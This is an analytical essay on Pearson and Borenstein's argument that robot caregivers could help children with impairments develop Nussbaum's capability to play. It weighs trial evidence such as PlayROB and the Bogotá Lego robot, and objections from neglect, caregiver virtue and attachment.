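# Yvette Pearson and Jason Borenstein on robot caregivers and children's capability to play

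## The paper's question and what it means by a capability to play

A robot caregiver is a machine that does some of the work of looking after a person, such as lifting, handing out medicine or keeping company. Around 2010 most public discussion of these machines concerned old people, because populations in countries such as Japan and Germany were ageing. In *The Intervention of Robot Caregivers and the Cultivation of Children’s Capability to Play*, Pearson and Borenstein (2011) asked instead whether robots could improve the lives of children with physical or cognitive limitations, which they call impairments, by giving them more chances to play. They concluded that an appropriately designed robot, working alongside human carers, could help. The journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* published the article online in September 2011 and in print in March 2013.

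Yvette Pearson was then in the philosophy department and the Institute for Ethics and Public Affairs at Old Dominion University in Norfolk, Virginia. Jason Borenstein worked in the Graduate Research Ethics Programs of Georgia Tech's School of Public Policy in Atlanta. Their joint work on robots runs from 2010 to 2021:

- 2010: an article on how robot caregivers might expand the freedom of carers and of the people they look after.
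- 2011: the article on play.
- 2013: Borenstein and Pearson's *Companion Robots and the Emotional Development of Children*, in the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology*.
- 2014: an article on how companion robots for children should look, including whether they should have a gender.
- 2021: a book chapter on robot companions and children's moral development.

Pearson and Borenstein's 2011 argument is about children with impairments. They suggest in one sentence of the introduction that a reader could extrapolate to children, and perhaps adults, without impairments, but they never argue for that step. They come closest in a passage about parents absorbed in their phones, whose children might get some companionship from a robot. But those children lack a parent's attention, which is a different problem from being unable to hold a toy and so lacking a means of playing that most children have.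 Pearson and Borenstein also do not claim that robots would be the only or the best help for children with impairments.

### Capability and functioning

To describe what these children are missing, Pearson and Borenstein use the capabilities approach, a way of judging how well people's lives are going that comes from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. In his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) asked what people should have equally. He pointed out that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A disabled person may need things to get about that an able-bodied person does not, so equal shares of goods can leave two people with very unequal lives.

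In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) says the approach's central question is what each person is able to do and to be. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, whether or not the person uses it. A functioning is the actual doing or being. In an example she borrows from Sen, a starving person and a fasting person have the same functioning with regard to nutrition but different capabilities, because only the fasting person could eat.

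Play works the same way. Two children might own the same toys and both not be playing this afternoon, one because she would rather look out of the window, the other because she cannot lift her arms and nobody is free to bring her the toys. They differ in what they could do, but not in what they own or what they are doing. Asking how satisfied they are may not reveal the difference either, since the second child may have stopped wanting what she cannot reach. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, calls wants that adjust in this way adaptive preferences. She reports that Sen used them to argue against measuring welfare by satisfaction, because women often adjust their wishes to their second-class status. Giving the second child a way to move the toys would increase her capability, even on days when she leaves them on the shelf.

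Nussbaum also distinguishes internal from combined capabilities. Internal capabilities are a person's developed traits and skills, including health, learning and movement. A combined capability is those traits and skills plus the conditions in which the person can actually choose to use them. For play, the skills might include knowing how to pretend or take turns, and the conditions might be toys within reach, free time and somebody to play with. A child can lose the combined capability to play by losing either the skills or the conditions.

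Sen never fixed a list of the capabilities that matter most, but Nussbaum lists ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She defines play as "Being able to laugh, to play, to enjoy recreational activities." She holds that a just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in all ten, with more help for those who need more to get there, and that a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. On her view, then, excellent treatment does not make up for a lack of play in the life of a seriously ill or disabled child, whose carers may have no energy left for anything but the treatment.

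Pearson and Borenstein cite both founders of the capabilities approach, Sen and Nussbaum, but they need Nussbaum's version, which lists play as a central capability. A reader who prefers Sen's open-ended version would need a separate argument that play is among the capabilities that count most. Nussbaum also allows a surrogate to exercise some capabilities for people with severe cognitive disabilities, and her example is voting. It is hard to see how a surrogate could exercise the capability to play, because a guardian who builds a tower of blocks on someone's behalf is the one playing.

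### The case for protecting play

Nussbaum's defence of the ninth item is short and concerns adults. She points to women who come home from a job to all the housework and caring, a "double day" that crowds out much else. She holds that play and the free use of imagination are part of what makes a life worthwhile, not only a means to other things. The worn-out carers whom Pearson and Borenstein describe fit this picture better than the children do. Pearson and Borenstein recognise this when they write that, for some carers, playing with the child may be the only chance to play at all.

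Pearson and Borenstein have to make their own case about the children. They too hold that play has value in itself, and they add that it nurtures the other central capabilities, so that a child who goes without it has fewer opportunities later. Their support for this second claim is thin. They quote a 2007 report from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which urged advocates to press for conditions in which every child can benefit from play, and they cite a radio feature on play and skills. The passage describes no experiment. They also cite research by Li and colleagues on children with cancer, who often lack the chance to play, and report that this lack can contribute to developmental delays and psychological problems. Illness and treatment could presumably cause some of those delays too. They call play "essential" to developing other capabilities, which is a stronger claim than their evidence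 supports. The more modest claim that play usually helps would serve their argument nearly as well.

If play does help, it has a further claim to attention as a "fertile" capability, one that tends to produce others. Dixon and Nussbaum (2012), in *Children’s Rights and a Capabilities Approach*, adopt this idea from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, and think a state short of money may reasonably begin with such capabilities. They are more cautious than Pearson and Borenstein about putting children first, however. Pearson and Borenstein write of a special obligation to develop children's capabilities and present this as following Nussbaum. In the later article, she and Dixon start from the view that everyone has an equal claim up to the threshold. They give children priority only on particular grounds, chiefly that children depend on the adults responsible for them and that acting early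 costs little compared with the benefit. A disabled child's play could meet either test, but someone would have to show that it does, and the carer would still have a claim to rest and recreation.

Another of Pearson and Borenstein's reasons is that choosing in play is practice for decisions outside it. With an adult supervising, a child can pick a game, see how it turns out and pick differently next time, and a bad choice does very little harm. Dixon and Nussbaum make a similar point about legal rights. Drawing on the legal scholar Emily Buss, they argue that letting young children decide some things within protected bounds helps them become able to decide well.

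Pearson and Borenstein argue that play probably matters even more for children whose impairments keep them out of politics and other activities that bring social approval. They suggest that being able to play might compensate for missing the praise that productive people receive. This is hard to reconcile with Nussbaum's rule against trading one capability for another, since she counts the social bases of self-respect as a central capability in their own right, under affiliation. Play does not remedy the wrong done to a child whom others treat as useless. Pearson and Borenstein are more convincing when they refuse to measure children by their future output. Some children will never hold a job, and some will not live to adulthood. Dixon and Nussbaum also reject self-support as the goal of education, because an accident can leave anyone dependent on others, however well educated.

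Most reasons based on a child's future do not apply to a child with a short life expectancy. As Pearson and Borenstein say, there is little point in teaching financial management to someone who will not grow up. Playing now still has value, and their claim that play is good in itself matters most in this case.

They also warn against mistaking a limit that institutions create for one that an impairment makes insurmountable. A child may be illiterate because there is no school to attend, or because of what they call a mental impairment, and they give severe cerebral palsy as an example of such an impairment. That is a bad example, because cerebral palsy is a disorder of movement and many people who have it have no intellectual disability. A reader who took the example at face value would make the kind of mistake Pearson and Borenstein warn against.

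Pearson and Borenstein argue that play needs protection because children may not learn it on their own. They cite Nussbaum, who wrote in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that it is "not precisely true" that children play by nature, since in some cultures girls get no opportunity to play and may not know how. Pearson and Borenstein extend the point to children with impairments, who might likewise never develop the capability if nobody around them treats play as important or gives them ways of doing it. The causes differ, custom in one case and bodily limits or exhausted carers in the other, but the comparison holds because both groups of children lack the practice they need to learn to play.

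### Whether adults can require play

Nussbaum prefers capabilities to functionings, but makes an exception for children. Although she thinks governments should not make adults live healthily, she accepts that adults may require some functionings of children, such as going to school, to prepare them for the capabilities of adult life. In a 2007 interview with the magazine Early Childhood Matters, she said that adults should be free to decline opportunities and live a traditional life, provided that they first had fully equal education and opportunities. She added that such equality requires schooling to be free, mandatory and equal for boys and girls.

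Pearson and Borenstein accept this exception for literacy and for physical and emotional health. They also want recreation to have a full place in every child's life, but they don't say whether adults may insist on it.

Play does not fit the exception well. Teachers who make a boy practise reading can leave him able to read even if he dislikes the lessons, but when a therapist makes him push a toy car along a line, whether he is playing depends on whether he had any say in it. Adults can insist on the conditions for play, such as an hour free of treatment, toys within reach and another child in the room. They can also teach a child to play. Nussbaum notes that people typically acquire an internal capability by some kind of functioning, so a child who has never played may need an adult to start a game that the child did not choose. It seems fair to count this as help with the capability to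 play if the child then takes over more of the decisions, including the decision to stop. A session that the adult keeps directing may be good therapy, but it is not free play, in which the child decides what happens.

This makes the capability hard to measure. Writing about voting, Nussbaum concedes that observers usually have to infer a capability from the functioning, even though someone who is able to vote may choose not to. A researcher who times how long a child plays with a robot has the same problem. A long session could reflect a free choice or the lack of anything better to do, and a child who stops after five minutes may be exercising the capability to play as fully as one who continues.

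### Three kinds of robot caregiver

Pearson and Borenstein use the term "robot caregiver" for three quite different kinds of machine. Chore robots, such as Care-O-bot 3 and CareBot, take over physical care tasks like lifting objects and giving out medication. Assistive play robots move toys or other objects at the child's command, like the toy robot for physically disabled children that Prazak and colleagues described in 2004. Social robots act as playmates or companions and respond to the child. Examples include Paro, a robotic seal, AIBO, a robotic dog, and Bandit, which the roboticist Maja Matarić used in a study of autistic children. One machine could fill two of these roles, for instance by fetching a ball on command and then joining in the game.

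Pearson and Borenstein say that robots differ in how much physical and intellectual engagement they offer, and that children with the same diagnosis can react quite differently. But they do not sort their evidence by kind of robot, and they should, because each kind has to be tested differently. A chore robot saves a carer time, and the child gains only if the carer has the energy and the wish to spend that time playing. Showing that the robot lifts things safely does not test whether this happens. An assistive play robot changes the child's surroundings. It need not be likeable, but the child must be able to work the controls and decide what happens to the toys. A social robot is supposed to change the child, by teaching her to share or take turns, so one would want to know whether she goes on to do so with people.

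We can therefore learn little from an autistic child's conversation with Bandit about a child who gets on easily with people but cannot grip a block. Evidence from adults applies even less well. Pearson and Borenstein cite a 2008 study by Banks and colleagues suggesting that robotic dogs can reduce loneliness, and they acknowledge that its subjects were elderly. The study was about company for nursing-home residents, and it gives no reason to expect that a medication robot or a device for moving toys would help a disabled child to play. The risks also differ between machines. A young child might well become attached to a robotic seal, but is much less likely to become attached to a machine that hands out pills.

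## How a robot could give a disabled child more chances to play

Pearson and Borenstein do not number the steps of their argument, but it has five:

1. Adults have a special obligation to help children develop the capability to play.
2. When a child needs a great deal of physical care, the care can use up the time and energy that play would take.
3. A robot can give the child back some of the lost chances.
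4. Good design and the continued presence of human carers can keep the harms within bounds.
5. A well-designed robot could therefore help such a child become able to play.

This conclusion is modest, and a few children who clearly benefited would almost be enough to establish it. Pearson and Borenstein go a little further in their abstract, writing that robots have "already helped some children with impairments." A parent or school deciding whether to buy a robot would also want to know how many children benefit, by how much, and whether something cheaper would work as well.

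Pearson and Borenstein give other reasons besides exhaustion why care crowds out play. Adults can come to see a sick child mainly as a patient, and some parents don't think recreation is part of a good carer's job. A robot might help a tired parent, but it would do little to change the mind of a parent who doesn't see play as their job. Later research adds obstacles outside the home. *An umbrella review of barriers, facilitators, and interventions for children and youth* (Abungin, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) brings together 18 reviews of active play, which involves moving about. The obstacles it lists include parents' lack of time and money, inaccessible playgrounds, poor transport, bullying and a shortage of trained staff. A robot that helps with care at home would not change most of these.

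Most of the evidence bears on the third step. A robot might give a child more chances to play by relieving her carers, by letting her handle toys herself, or by showing adults what she can do.

### Relief for carers

Pearson and Borenstein rely on *The health of caregivers for children with disabilities*, by Murphy, Christian and colleagues (2006), for their account of carers' health. They cite its finding that nearly all the carers described harm to their physical and mental health, and that carers often left their own illnesses untreated because they lacked time or had no one to take over. Murphy and colleagues used questionnaires and focus groups with 40 parents and other carers in Utah. Forty-one per cent said that their health had got worse over the past year, which they blamed on a lack of time, control and energy. All 40 looked after a disabled child, so we can't tell from this figure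 how many other parents would have said the same. *Mental health in children with and without disabilities*, a Swedish study from 2025, compared carers of disabled children with other carers and found that they were more likely to report worse general health, anxiety, pain and trouble sleeping.

The carers' need is real, but it is less clear that meeting it would lead to more play. Pearson and Borenstein hope that a robot will give carers time for their own needs and also free up time for recreation, but a mother cannot spend the same hour seeing her doctor and playing with her child. Their best answer is that a rested carer will be less tense with the child afterwards. That seems likely enough, though they admit that researchers do not fully understand how a carer's poor health affects the child. They also cite studies in which animal-assisted therapy improved the mood of carers as well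 as patients, but a chore robot would have to help by saving time rather than by providing companionship.

Pearson and Borenstein cite no trial in which a chore robot takes over part of a disabled child's care and someone records what the carer does with the time saved. This part of their argument needs such evidence, which still seems to be scarce. According to *Human-centered design and early evaluation of an interface* (2025), research on robots that help with daily tasks has dealt mostly with adults.

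The closest evidence comes from Austria and is discouraging. Kronreif (2009), in *Robot Systems for Play in Education and Therapy of Disabled Children*, describes PlayROB, a robot that places Lego bricks for children who cannot do it by hand. He coordinated the project and was enthusiastic about it, but he reports that the robot made extra work for overworked teachers and therapists, even after his team had shortened its setup time. Staff used the robots rather less than planned. The school in the trial, which had a fixed timetable and too few staff, held fewer sessions than the two therapy centres, and all three places had trouble finding a permanent room for the robot.

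PlayROB is an assistive play robot that was not designed to save labour, so its record does not rule out the hope that chore robots could give families more time. But any robot needs someone to set it up, supervise it and fix it when it fails, so a chore robot would give a family more time only if it saved more work than it created.

### Getting at the toys

There is much better evidence that a robot can let a child play with things she could not otherwise move. PlayROB has a gripper that travels along three straight axes above a building area. The child decides what to build, picks a brick, steers the gripper to a spot and has it put the brick down. According to LUDI's *Robot assisted Play*, an entry in an online collection of play technologies for disabled children, she can control the robot with five keys, a mouth-operated mouse or a single switch. With the switch, the robot runs through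 the options one at a time and she presses when it reaches the one she wants.

Prazak, Kronreif and colleagues (2004) reported the first trial, the one Pearson and Borenstein cite. Three able-bodied children aged five to seven tried the prototype for three sessions each. Three disabled children aged nine to eleven then used it. One had several physical impairments, one had weakness in all four limbs, and one had a spinal cord condition. The team did not measure performance, because at this stage they wanted to know whether the children liked the robot and could follow the controls. Most could follow them. One disabled child, who also had a cognitive impairment, struggled to make the robot do anything useful to him. LUDI confirms that children with multiple impairments found the system hard to understand.

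One girl in the trial insisted on playing for more than an hour and said she enjoyed it because this was "the first time she could play herself" without needing another person. Pearson and Borenstein quote her while discussing the worry that children may come to prefer robots to people, but her remark is more relevant to their main argument. She was pleased to play without help, which is different from preferring the robot's company. In Nussbaum's terms, she already had the skill and the wish to play, and the robot supplied a missing condition. Her remark is the best evidence in their article, though it is one child's comment on a new machine.

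Pearson and Borenstein do not cite the larger trial that followed, although its results were in print well before 2011. From the winter of 2004, Kronreif's team installed six redesigned robots at three Austrian institutions. About five to ten children at each institution used them regularly. All had significant physical disabilities, most also had some degree of intellectual disability, and most could not speak. The robot logged how long each session lasted, how many bricks and types of brick the child used, how fast she placed them and how much of the area she covered.

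Until March 2006 the children built whatever they liked. Their figures became more complex, and staff reported that playing on their own helped their self-esteem a lot. The team then introduced set tasks, first as spoken instructions, then as models to copy and finally as building plans. Most of the children could not work from a plan, and some who tried the set tasks had less fun than before. Over the whole trial, many children became quicker and more accurate and used a wider range of bricks. Staff also saw better concentration and spatial perception, and no real loss of interest.

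Kronreif concludes that the project "fully achieved" its aim of making autonomous play possible, but his own figures are more mixed. At one institution, seven children played regularly for six months, and by the end one could play with no help and another with only a little spoken help. The other five presumably still needed an adult beside them, which falls short of autonomy and helps explain the staff's extra work. He describes no comparison group, so some of the progress may have come from growing older or from ordinary lessons. Placing bricks faster shows skill with the machine, which a child could gain without playing more freely.

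In *Playfulness in Children with Limited Motor Abilities When Using a Robot*, Rios, Adams and colleagues (2016) came closer to measuring play itself. They worked in Bogotá with four children aged five to nine who had cerebral palsy and very limited use of their hands and legs. Each child played with their mother for 15 minutes, twice a week, for about 14 weeks. For the first five to eight sessions, they used only the child's own toys. For the next ten, they could also use a robot, a small Lego vehicle with a scoop, which the child drove by pressing large switches with a hand, the head, a forearm or a foot. A month later, they played three more times without it. The children got the robot after different numbers of sessions, so the researchers could check whether playfulness rose when they got it or just as the weeks passed.

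An observer scored every session on the Test of Playfulness. Its 29 items cover how much the child plays for its own sake, how much she controls what happens, how freely she pretends or makes mischief, and how well she gives and reads cues. The final score ranges from −3 to +3. All four children's scores rose significantly with the robot, and three kept some of the gain a month later, although their scores were falling. One girl's score improved but stayed below zero.

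The researchers noted that before the robot came, the mothers of the two children with the least hand use often moved all the toys while the child watched. With the robot, the child drove it to a toy and the mother asked what to do next. One boy wanted his mother to load a toy about five times the robot's size onto it. She refused, he insisted, and the robot carried the toy a short way.

There are reasons for caution. The first author ran the sessions and scored them, so she knew when the robot was in use, though a second trained observer's scores agreed with hers in 18 of the 19 sessions that both rated. Novelty may have raised the scores, but they kept rising over the ten robot sessions, when one would expect its effect to fade. I put more weight on who took part. Every child had to be able to follow a two-step instruction and steer the robot with two switches, and ten families who wanted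 to join did not meet the criteria. The researchers also excluded families who played with the child less than twice a week. Those are the families Pearson and Borenstein have in mind, in which care has left no time for play.

The kind of session seems to matter too. Rios and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which children with developmental disabilities used a robot in structured occupational therapy and did not become significantly more playful. Those studies also differed from theirs in other ways, but the contrast fits the Austrian children's preference for building what they liked.

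Even in free play, a robot may narrow what a child does. Adams, Rios and colleagues note that the Bogotá children mostly moved objects around and did little pretending. In their own pilot study in 2015, ten typically developing children aged three to eight pretended less when they played through a robot than when they used their hands. The children pretended more once a researcher had shown them how, for instance by making the robot "feed" the toy animals. The result may not apply to children who have never held a toy, because they may not find a robot a nuisance the way children used to handling toys might. Still, it suggests that access to toys gives a child some kinds of play sooner than others.

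Some children can hold a toy but have nobody to play with. Pearson and Borenstein suggest that such a child could learn about give and take from a robot programmed to share. Telepresence robots, which are screens on wheels that a child at home steers around her school, address the problem more directly by letting her play with her own classmates. In *The Power of Robot-mediated Play*, Ahumada-Newhart, Schneider and Riek (2023) interviewed 53 American schoolchildren whom illness kept at home, along with some of their parents, teachers and classmates. Schools had issued the robots for lessons, and the interviewers did not ask about play, but it came up anyway. The children chased friends down corridors, dressed the robot up, spun it in circles and told jokes at lunch, and one won a hula hoop contest.

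The researchers picked these 53 from 84 cases because they had mentioned play, so the study is better evidence of what homebound children can do with such a robot than of how many will do it. The researchers also did not compare the children with others who played in person, which makes their claim of similar benefits hard to assess. Many of the children wished that the robot, which could not pick anything up, had arms and hands. PlayROB can pick things up but does not give children the company that this robot did.

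### Abilities that tests miss

A child who can neither speak nor point is hard to test, so adults may underestimate her and offer her games that are too simple. Pearson and Borenstein argue that a robot can correct this. They report that the children studied in *Robot Skills and Cognitive Performance of Preschool Children* (Poletz, Encarnação and colleagues, 2010) had been thought "untestable" because of their impairments, and that unstructured play with robots revealed abilities their teachers had missed.

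That is a mistake. Poletz and colleagues gave structured tasks to 18 typically developing children aged three to five. Each child used switches to drive a Lego vehicle. The child had to hold a switch down until the vehicle knocked over some blocks, release it to stop at a given place, choose between a left and a right switch, and finally turn and drive forward in the right order. All 18 managed the first task every time. On the last, the three-year-olds succeeded in 4 of 61 attempts and the five-year-olds in 39 of 43. Poletz and colleagues wanted to find out at what age children usually grasp the idea behind each task, so that researchers could later use the tasks to estimate a disabled child's understanding.

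The error probably comes from the paper's closing pages, where Poletz and colleagues mention two earlier studies by the same University of Alberta group. The remark about teachers underestimating children refers to a 2005 study in which twelve severely disabled children aged six to 14 used switches to move a robotic arm through a fixed series of steps and uncover a hidden toy. The word "untestable" refers to the second study, *Using Lego Robots to Estimate Cognitive Ability in Children*, by Cook, Adams and colleagues, published in a journal in 2011.

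Cook and colleagues worked for four weeks with ten children aged four to ten who had cerebral palsy or similar conditions and could not speak. They rated each child's use of a Lego robot vehicle from 0 (no interest) to 6 (making and carrying out a plan). Seven of the ten had no score on a standard intelligence test, though the researchers acknowledged that they might not have adapted the test well enough. Five of those seven showed some understanding with the robot. Three understood that pressing the switch made something happen, another could also stop the robot by letting go, and a four-year-old could choose between two switches to knock over blocks. The other two showed no interest.

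The claim that a robot can reveal a child's understanding when a standard test cannot still holds after the correction, but the gains were mostly small. The three children who did best with the robot were the three who had been able to take the test. Among the others, the four-year-old's result is the most striking, because Cook and colleagues wrote that typical children develop the skill at five or six. However, Poletz and colleagues, in the study that Pearson and Borenstein misreported, found that even three-year-olds usually chose the correct switch. The four-year-old was probably doing what many children of that age can do, which is still worth knowing about a child nobody had managed to test.

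The correction undoes one of Pearson and Borenstein's inferences. They conclude from the supposed finding about unstructured play that highly structured play with a robot may be neither necessary nor desirable. But the teachers in the robotic-arm study changed their minds after watching a structured task, so a tightly structured task can work well for finding out what a child understands. The Austrian and Colombian trials give better reasons for keeping play itself open-ended.

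Finding out what a child can do also doesn't by itself give her more play. Somebody has to act on the discovery, and Cook and colleagues did not follow the children to see whether anyone did. Occasionally, though, a child revealed an ability while playing. The researchers asked one nine-year-old girl to drive her toy princess past some obstacles to a party at a castle. She decided instead to fetch a tree from the toy forest and decorate it, and they took this as the first sign that she had a plan of her own.

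### Recent reviews and simpler aids

Trials since then have been small. *Tactile Interaction with Socially Assistive Robots for Children with Physical Disabilities*, a 2025 review by Mouzehkesh Pirborj, Mills and colleagues, found nine studies published between 2010 and 2024 in which physically disabled children could touch a social robot. The studies had between three and 42 children and usually aimed to help with therapy, for example by making exercises less dull, so they provide little evidence about free play. The reviewers excluded robotic arms, and therefore machines like PlayROB. They also cite an estimate that only 3.5 per cent of disabled children use robots.

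Some evidence also supports simpler aids. Abungin and colleagues conclude that modified ride-on toy cars and communication devices help disabled children take part in active play. But the two most recent trials of small powered vehicles are not obviously stronger in design than the robot studies. *The effects of family directed power mobility* (2025) measured very young children with severe impairments before and after three months with a modified car, and *Promoting agency and communication through powered mobility* (2026) followed a single group of toddlers through 12 planned sessions. A car also serves a different purpose from a robot. It takes a child to where other children are playing, but she may still be unable to pick up a block when she gets there.

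Cost matters more than this literature usually acknowledges. Reichenberger, van der Watt and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping play-based interventions for children with disabilities in LMICs*, note that over 90 per cent of disabled children live in low- and middle-income countries. A useful robot need not be expensive. The Lego vehicle in Bogotá was cheap, and Panelli, Guerrieri and Bonarini (2025), in *Play robots to develop competences*, draw on more than 20 years of work on low-cost play robots. But cheap robots can break, and in Bogotá a wheel and the scoop came off during some sessions, so the mothers had to learn to reassemble the robot.

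Cook and colleagues asked teachers whether the children treated the robot differently from ordinary switch toys, which do one thing when a switch is pressed. The teachers said that the more able children did, because they had realised that the robot could carry things from place to place and do something new each time. A switch toy would have worked nearly as well for the children who had got no further than cause and effect, since they used the robot much as they would any switch toy. One girl was more interested in the switch than in anything it controlled.

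## Objections from neglect, attachment and deception, and the authors' replies

Pearson and Borenstein's argument depends on its fourth step, the claim that good design and the continued presence of human carers can limit a robot's harms. By 2011 other writers had described several such harms. Most were thinking of frail old people, babies or toddlers, not disabled children at play, so some of their objections apply to this proposal better than others.

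### Neglect

*In the hands of machines?*, by Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), a philosopher and an aged-care consultant in Melbourne, makes an economic case for the worry about neglect. A care home that saves labour with a robot can keep its staff and give residents more attention, or it can keep its level of service and employ fewer people. The Sparrows expect homes to cut staff, whatever the designers intend, because staff account for 75 to 80 per cent of running costs in Australian high-care homes. Residents would lose company as well as practical help, because for many frail people the person who washes them or cleans the room is the only regular company they have.

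Parents do not run their homes for profit, so the argument applies less to them than to paid help such as school aides and respite carers. In *On the Possible Impact of Robotic Childcare on Children's Brain Development*, Evers and Farisco similarly raise the possibility that if home robots cost a state less, politicians might push to replace even nurseries that work well. A council that had given a family a robot might likewise cut the family's respite hours, leaving the parents no less tired than before. Pearson and Borenstein do not discuss this risk.

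Pearson and Borenstein worry more about the carer's temptation to withdraw. They grant that relying on a robot could change how carers see their duties, and that a robot working on its own is more troubling in this respect than one that assists somebody. But they reply that neglect is not "preordained". Adults who want to shirk their duties can already leave a child in front of the television. Sometimes leaving a child with a robot might even be the responsible choice, since a drunk or distraught adult could put the child in more danger by staying.

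The Sparrows write that robots will "inevitably" replace staff, and Pearson and Borenstein are right to resist that word. But a robot could make neglect more common even if neglect isn't inevitable, and it could tempt carers to neglect a child in ways that a television cannot, because a robot can fetch her medicine and call her by name.

The drunk adult is a weak example. The child may be safer away from him, but she needs a sober adult, and leaving her with a robot breaks Pearson and Borenstein's own condition that a human carer should stay close at hand. In *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010), Sharkey and Sharkey consider a more extreme version of the argument, accepting that a robot might be better than the near-total lack of human contact in Romania's worst orphanages, but only as a last resort. They fear that people will use "better than nothing" to justify robots where more staff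 are needed. In *Robots in aged care* (2015), Sparrow similarly points out that people widely see it as a moral failing when human carers don't treat old people with respect. One can demand that a human carer do better. Evers and Farisco are more sympathetic to the example. They think a neutral robot is arguably preferable to an aggressive carer, but add that children learn to recognise and cope with emotions by living among people who have them.

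Pearson and Borenstein also say it is unclear whether leaving someone with a robot would always count as neglect. The Sharkeys agree that the law is unclear and find this alarming. They describe a British case in which two parents went to work and left their 16-month-old alone for up to three hours, on about three occasions. The child was not physically harmed, but both parents received two-year prison sentences. The Sharkeys think a prosecutor would have struggled to prove negligence if a robot had been watching the child and could have alerted parents a few minutes away. Emotional harm is much harder to show in court than physical danger.

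Some evidence suggests that a robot can increase human contact. Sharkey and Wood, in *The Paro seal robot*, review studies in which care-home residents, many with dementia, talked more to one another when the robotic seal was in the room. In one randomised trial with 40 older residents, those who had group sessions with Paro became less lonely than those who went on bus trips or did bingo and crafts. Sharkey and Wood count this evidence against some of the Sparrows' claims, and it does show that a robot need not isolate people. However, an activities organiser led the Paro sessions, and the Sparrows predicted that managers would use robots to save money on such staff. Sharkey and Wood also say it is unclear what good Paro would do an old person left alone with it.

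### What carers would lose

Handing care to robots may also harm carers. Pearson and Borenstein cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor's 2011 argument that people develop virtues such as empathy and reciprocity partly by caring for others, and may not develop them if machines take over the care. Vallor connected this loss to three of Nussbaum's central capabilities: affiliation, practical reason and emotions. The objection is awkward for Pearson and Borenstein because it uses their own theory to identify a harm to carers.

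Pearson and Borenstein hardly answer Vallor's question about what happens to people who no longer care for anyone. Straight after describing her view, they say that robots might limit the damage done by adults who fail in their duties or care badly, but that concerns the harm a child might be spared.

Pearson and Borenstein have a better answer in their own account of exhausted carers. A father who has spent the day lifting, feeding and giving medicine may have no patience left, and more of this work is unlikely to make him more empathetic. If a robot did some of the lifting and he spent the time playing with his daughter, he would still be caring for her. Vallor's objection is strongest against handing care over to robots altogether, whereas Pearson and Borenstein propose that people and robots share it.

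Which tasks the robot takes over still matters. The Sharkeys warn that bathing, dressing and feeding help form the bond between a young child and her carer, so a machine that did this "dull and dirty" work could remove some of their closest contact. This is a particular problem for the chore robot. Pearson and Borenstein treat physical care mainly as taking time from play, but a parent can sing or tease while dressing a child. They mention combining play with care and fairly say that it is not always practical. A robot that fetched equipment or did the laundry would free time with less harm to the relationship than one that bathed the child.

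### Attachment

The Sharkeys' main argument concerns attachment, the lasting emotional bond between a young child and a main carer. It begins with research by Mary Ainsworth and others on what makes this bond secure. The carer needs to notice and understand the child's signals and respond promptly and appropriately. Psychologists call this maternal sensitivity, even when the carer is not the mother.

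A secure bond helps a child to explore and to understand other people. In one experiment the Sharkeys describe, ten-month-old babies crawled towards a toy across a transparent panel over what looked like a sheer drop. They carried on if their mothers smiled and nodded, and backed away if their mothers looked fearful. The babies used the face of an adult they trusted to judge whether it was safe to cross.

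The Sharkeys then distinguish between responding to a child's signal and responding appropriately. A robot can react every time a child cries, and such reactions hold her attention. But a child crying over a lost toy needs a different response from a child crying because someone has abused her. A carer has to work out the cause, often from things that happened hours earlier, and try something else if the first guess is wrong. The Sharkeys argue that a machine could classify every facial expression correctly and still be unable to do this. They conclude that a child left mainly to a robot would at best form an insecure attachment to it, and would more probably develop an attachment disorder.

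The conclusion is an extrapolation, as they acknowledge, because nobody has raised children with robots to test it, and it would be unethical to try. The evidence on insecure attachment comes from children with insensitive, depressed or frightening human carers, and a robot's care might be inadequate in different ways. Still, the argument gives parents good reason not to try raising children with robots. The argument may be stronger for some disabled children. A child with cerebral palsy may be unable to smile or reach when she wants to, so even her parents need time to learn what her movements mean. A robot designed to read typical faces would presumably do worse.

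Pearson and Borenstein accept much of this. They think it is probably unwise to let a robot be the only carer that feeds and holds an infant, or to let a child become dependent on a robot before she can understand what it is. They reply that bonding with a robot might do less harm if the child is also bonding with a main human carer. The Sharkeys similarly say that occasional use should not be harmful, especially for a child who is securely attached to a person.

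This reply works only where the child has a sound bond with a human carer, and the carer's exhaustion can strain that bond. The Sharkeys cite research finding that babies with withdrawn or depressed mothers were more likely to form insecure attachments. Many of the carers Pearson and Borenstein describe are in poor health, so a robot that did chores while they rested might strengthen the bond. A social robot that kept the child quiet could hide that the bond was weakening.

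Pearson and Borenstein also cite the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's warning against assuming that we have direct access to other people's inner states. They say a child's beliefs about what a person feels are not necessarily more accurate than her beliefs about a robot. That may be so, but a child who thinks a robot misses her is making a more basic mistake than one who misjudges her mother's mood, because the robot has no feelings at all. In any case, the Sharkeys' argument does not depend on what the child believes, because a girl who knew that her robot was a machine would still go without the responses she needed from it.

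The Sharkeys disagree with Pearson and Borenstein about how robots compare with television. Pearson and Borenstein say that a child's preferring a robot's company to a parent's would not necessarily be more unsettling than some children's preference for television or video games. They see the danger as a lack of moderation, and suggest that robots might even be less damaging because they are more interactive. The Sharkeys agree that a couple of hours a day with a robot would probably do no more harm than television, provided that adults are careful about what it may do. But they point out that small children get restless in front of a television, so a parent has to stay near or keep looking in. To sell well, a childcare robot must allow much longer absences by keeping the child safe and amused, and its seller would ideally want the child to grow fond of it too. The Sharkeys therefore think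 that the interactivity Pearson and Borenstein count in the robot's favour is what makes long absences possible.

The Sharkeys' example is a talking Hello Kitty robot marketed to people without much time to stay with their child. In an online review, a self-described single executive mother wrote that it kept her 18-month-old occupied "for hours on end" and that she had found the child asleep around it at one in the morning. The Sharkeys could not authenticate the reviews and do not offer them as rigorous evidence. The advertising is better evidence of how sellers may present such robots, regardless of what philosophers recommend.

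### Do robots draw children towards people?

Pearson and Borenstein respond to the fear that robots will isolate children by citing Maja Matarić's work with the robot Bandit. Autistic children were more inclined to interact with people when robots were present, even with people who were not engaging with the robot. One boy wanted Bandit to play tag. When he realised that it would not, he said, "Now I know how my teachers feel." This stunned observers, who had not realised he was aware of his teachers' frustration.

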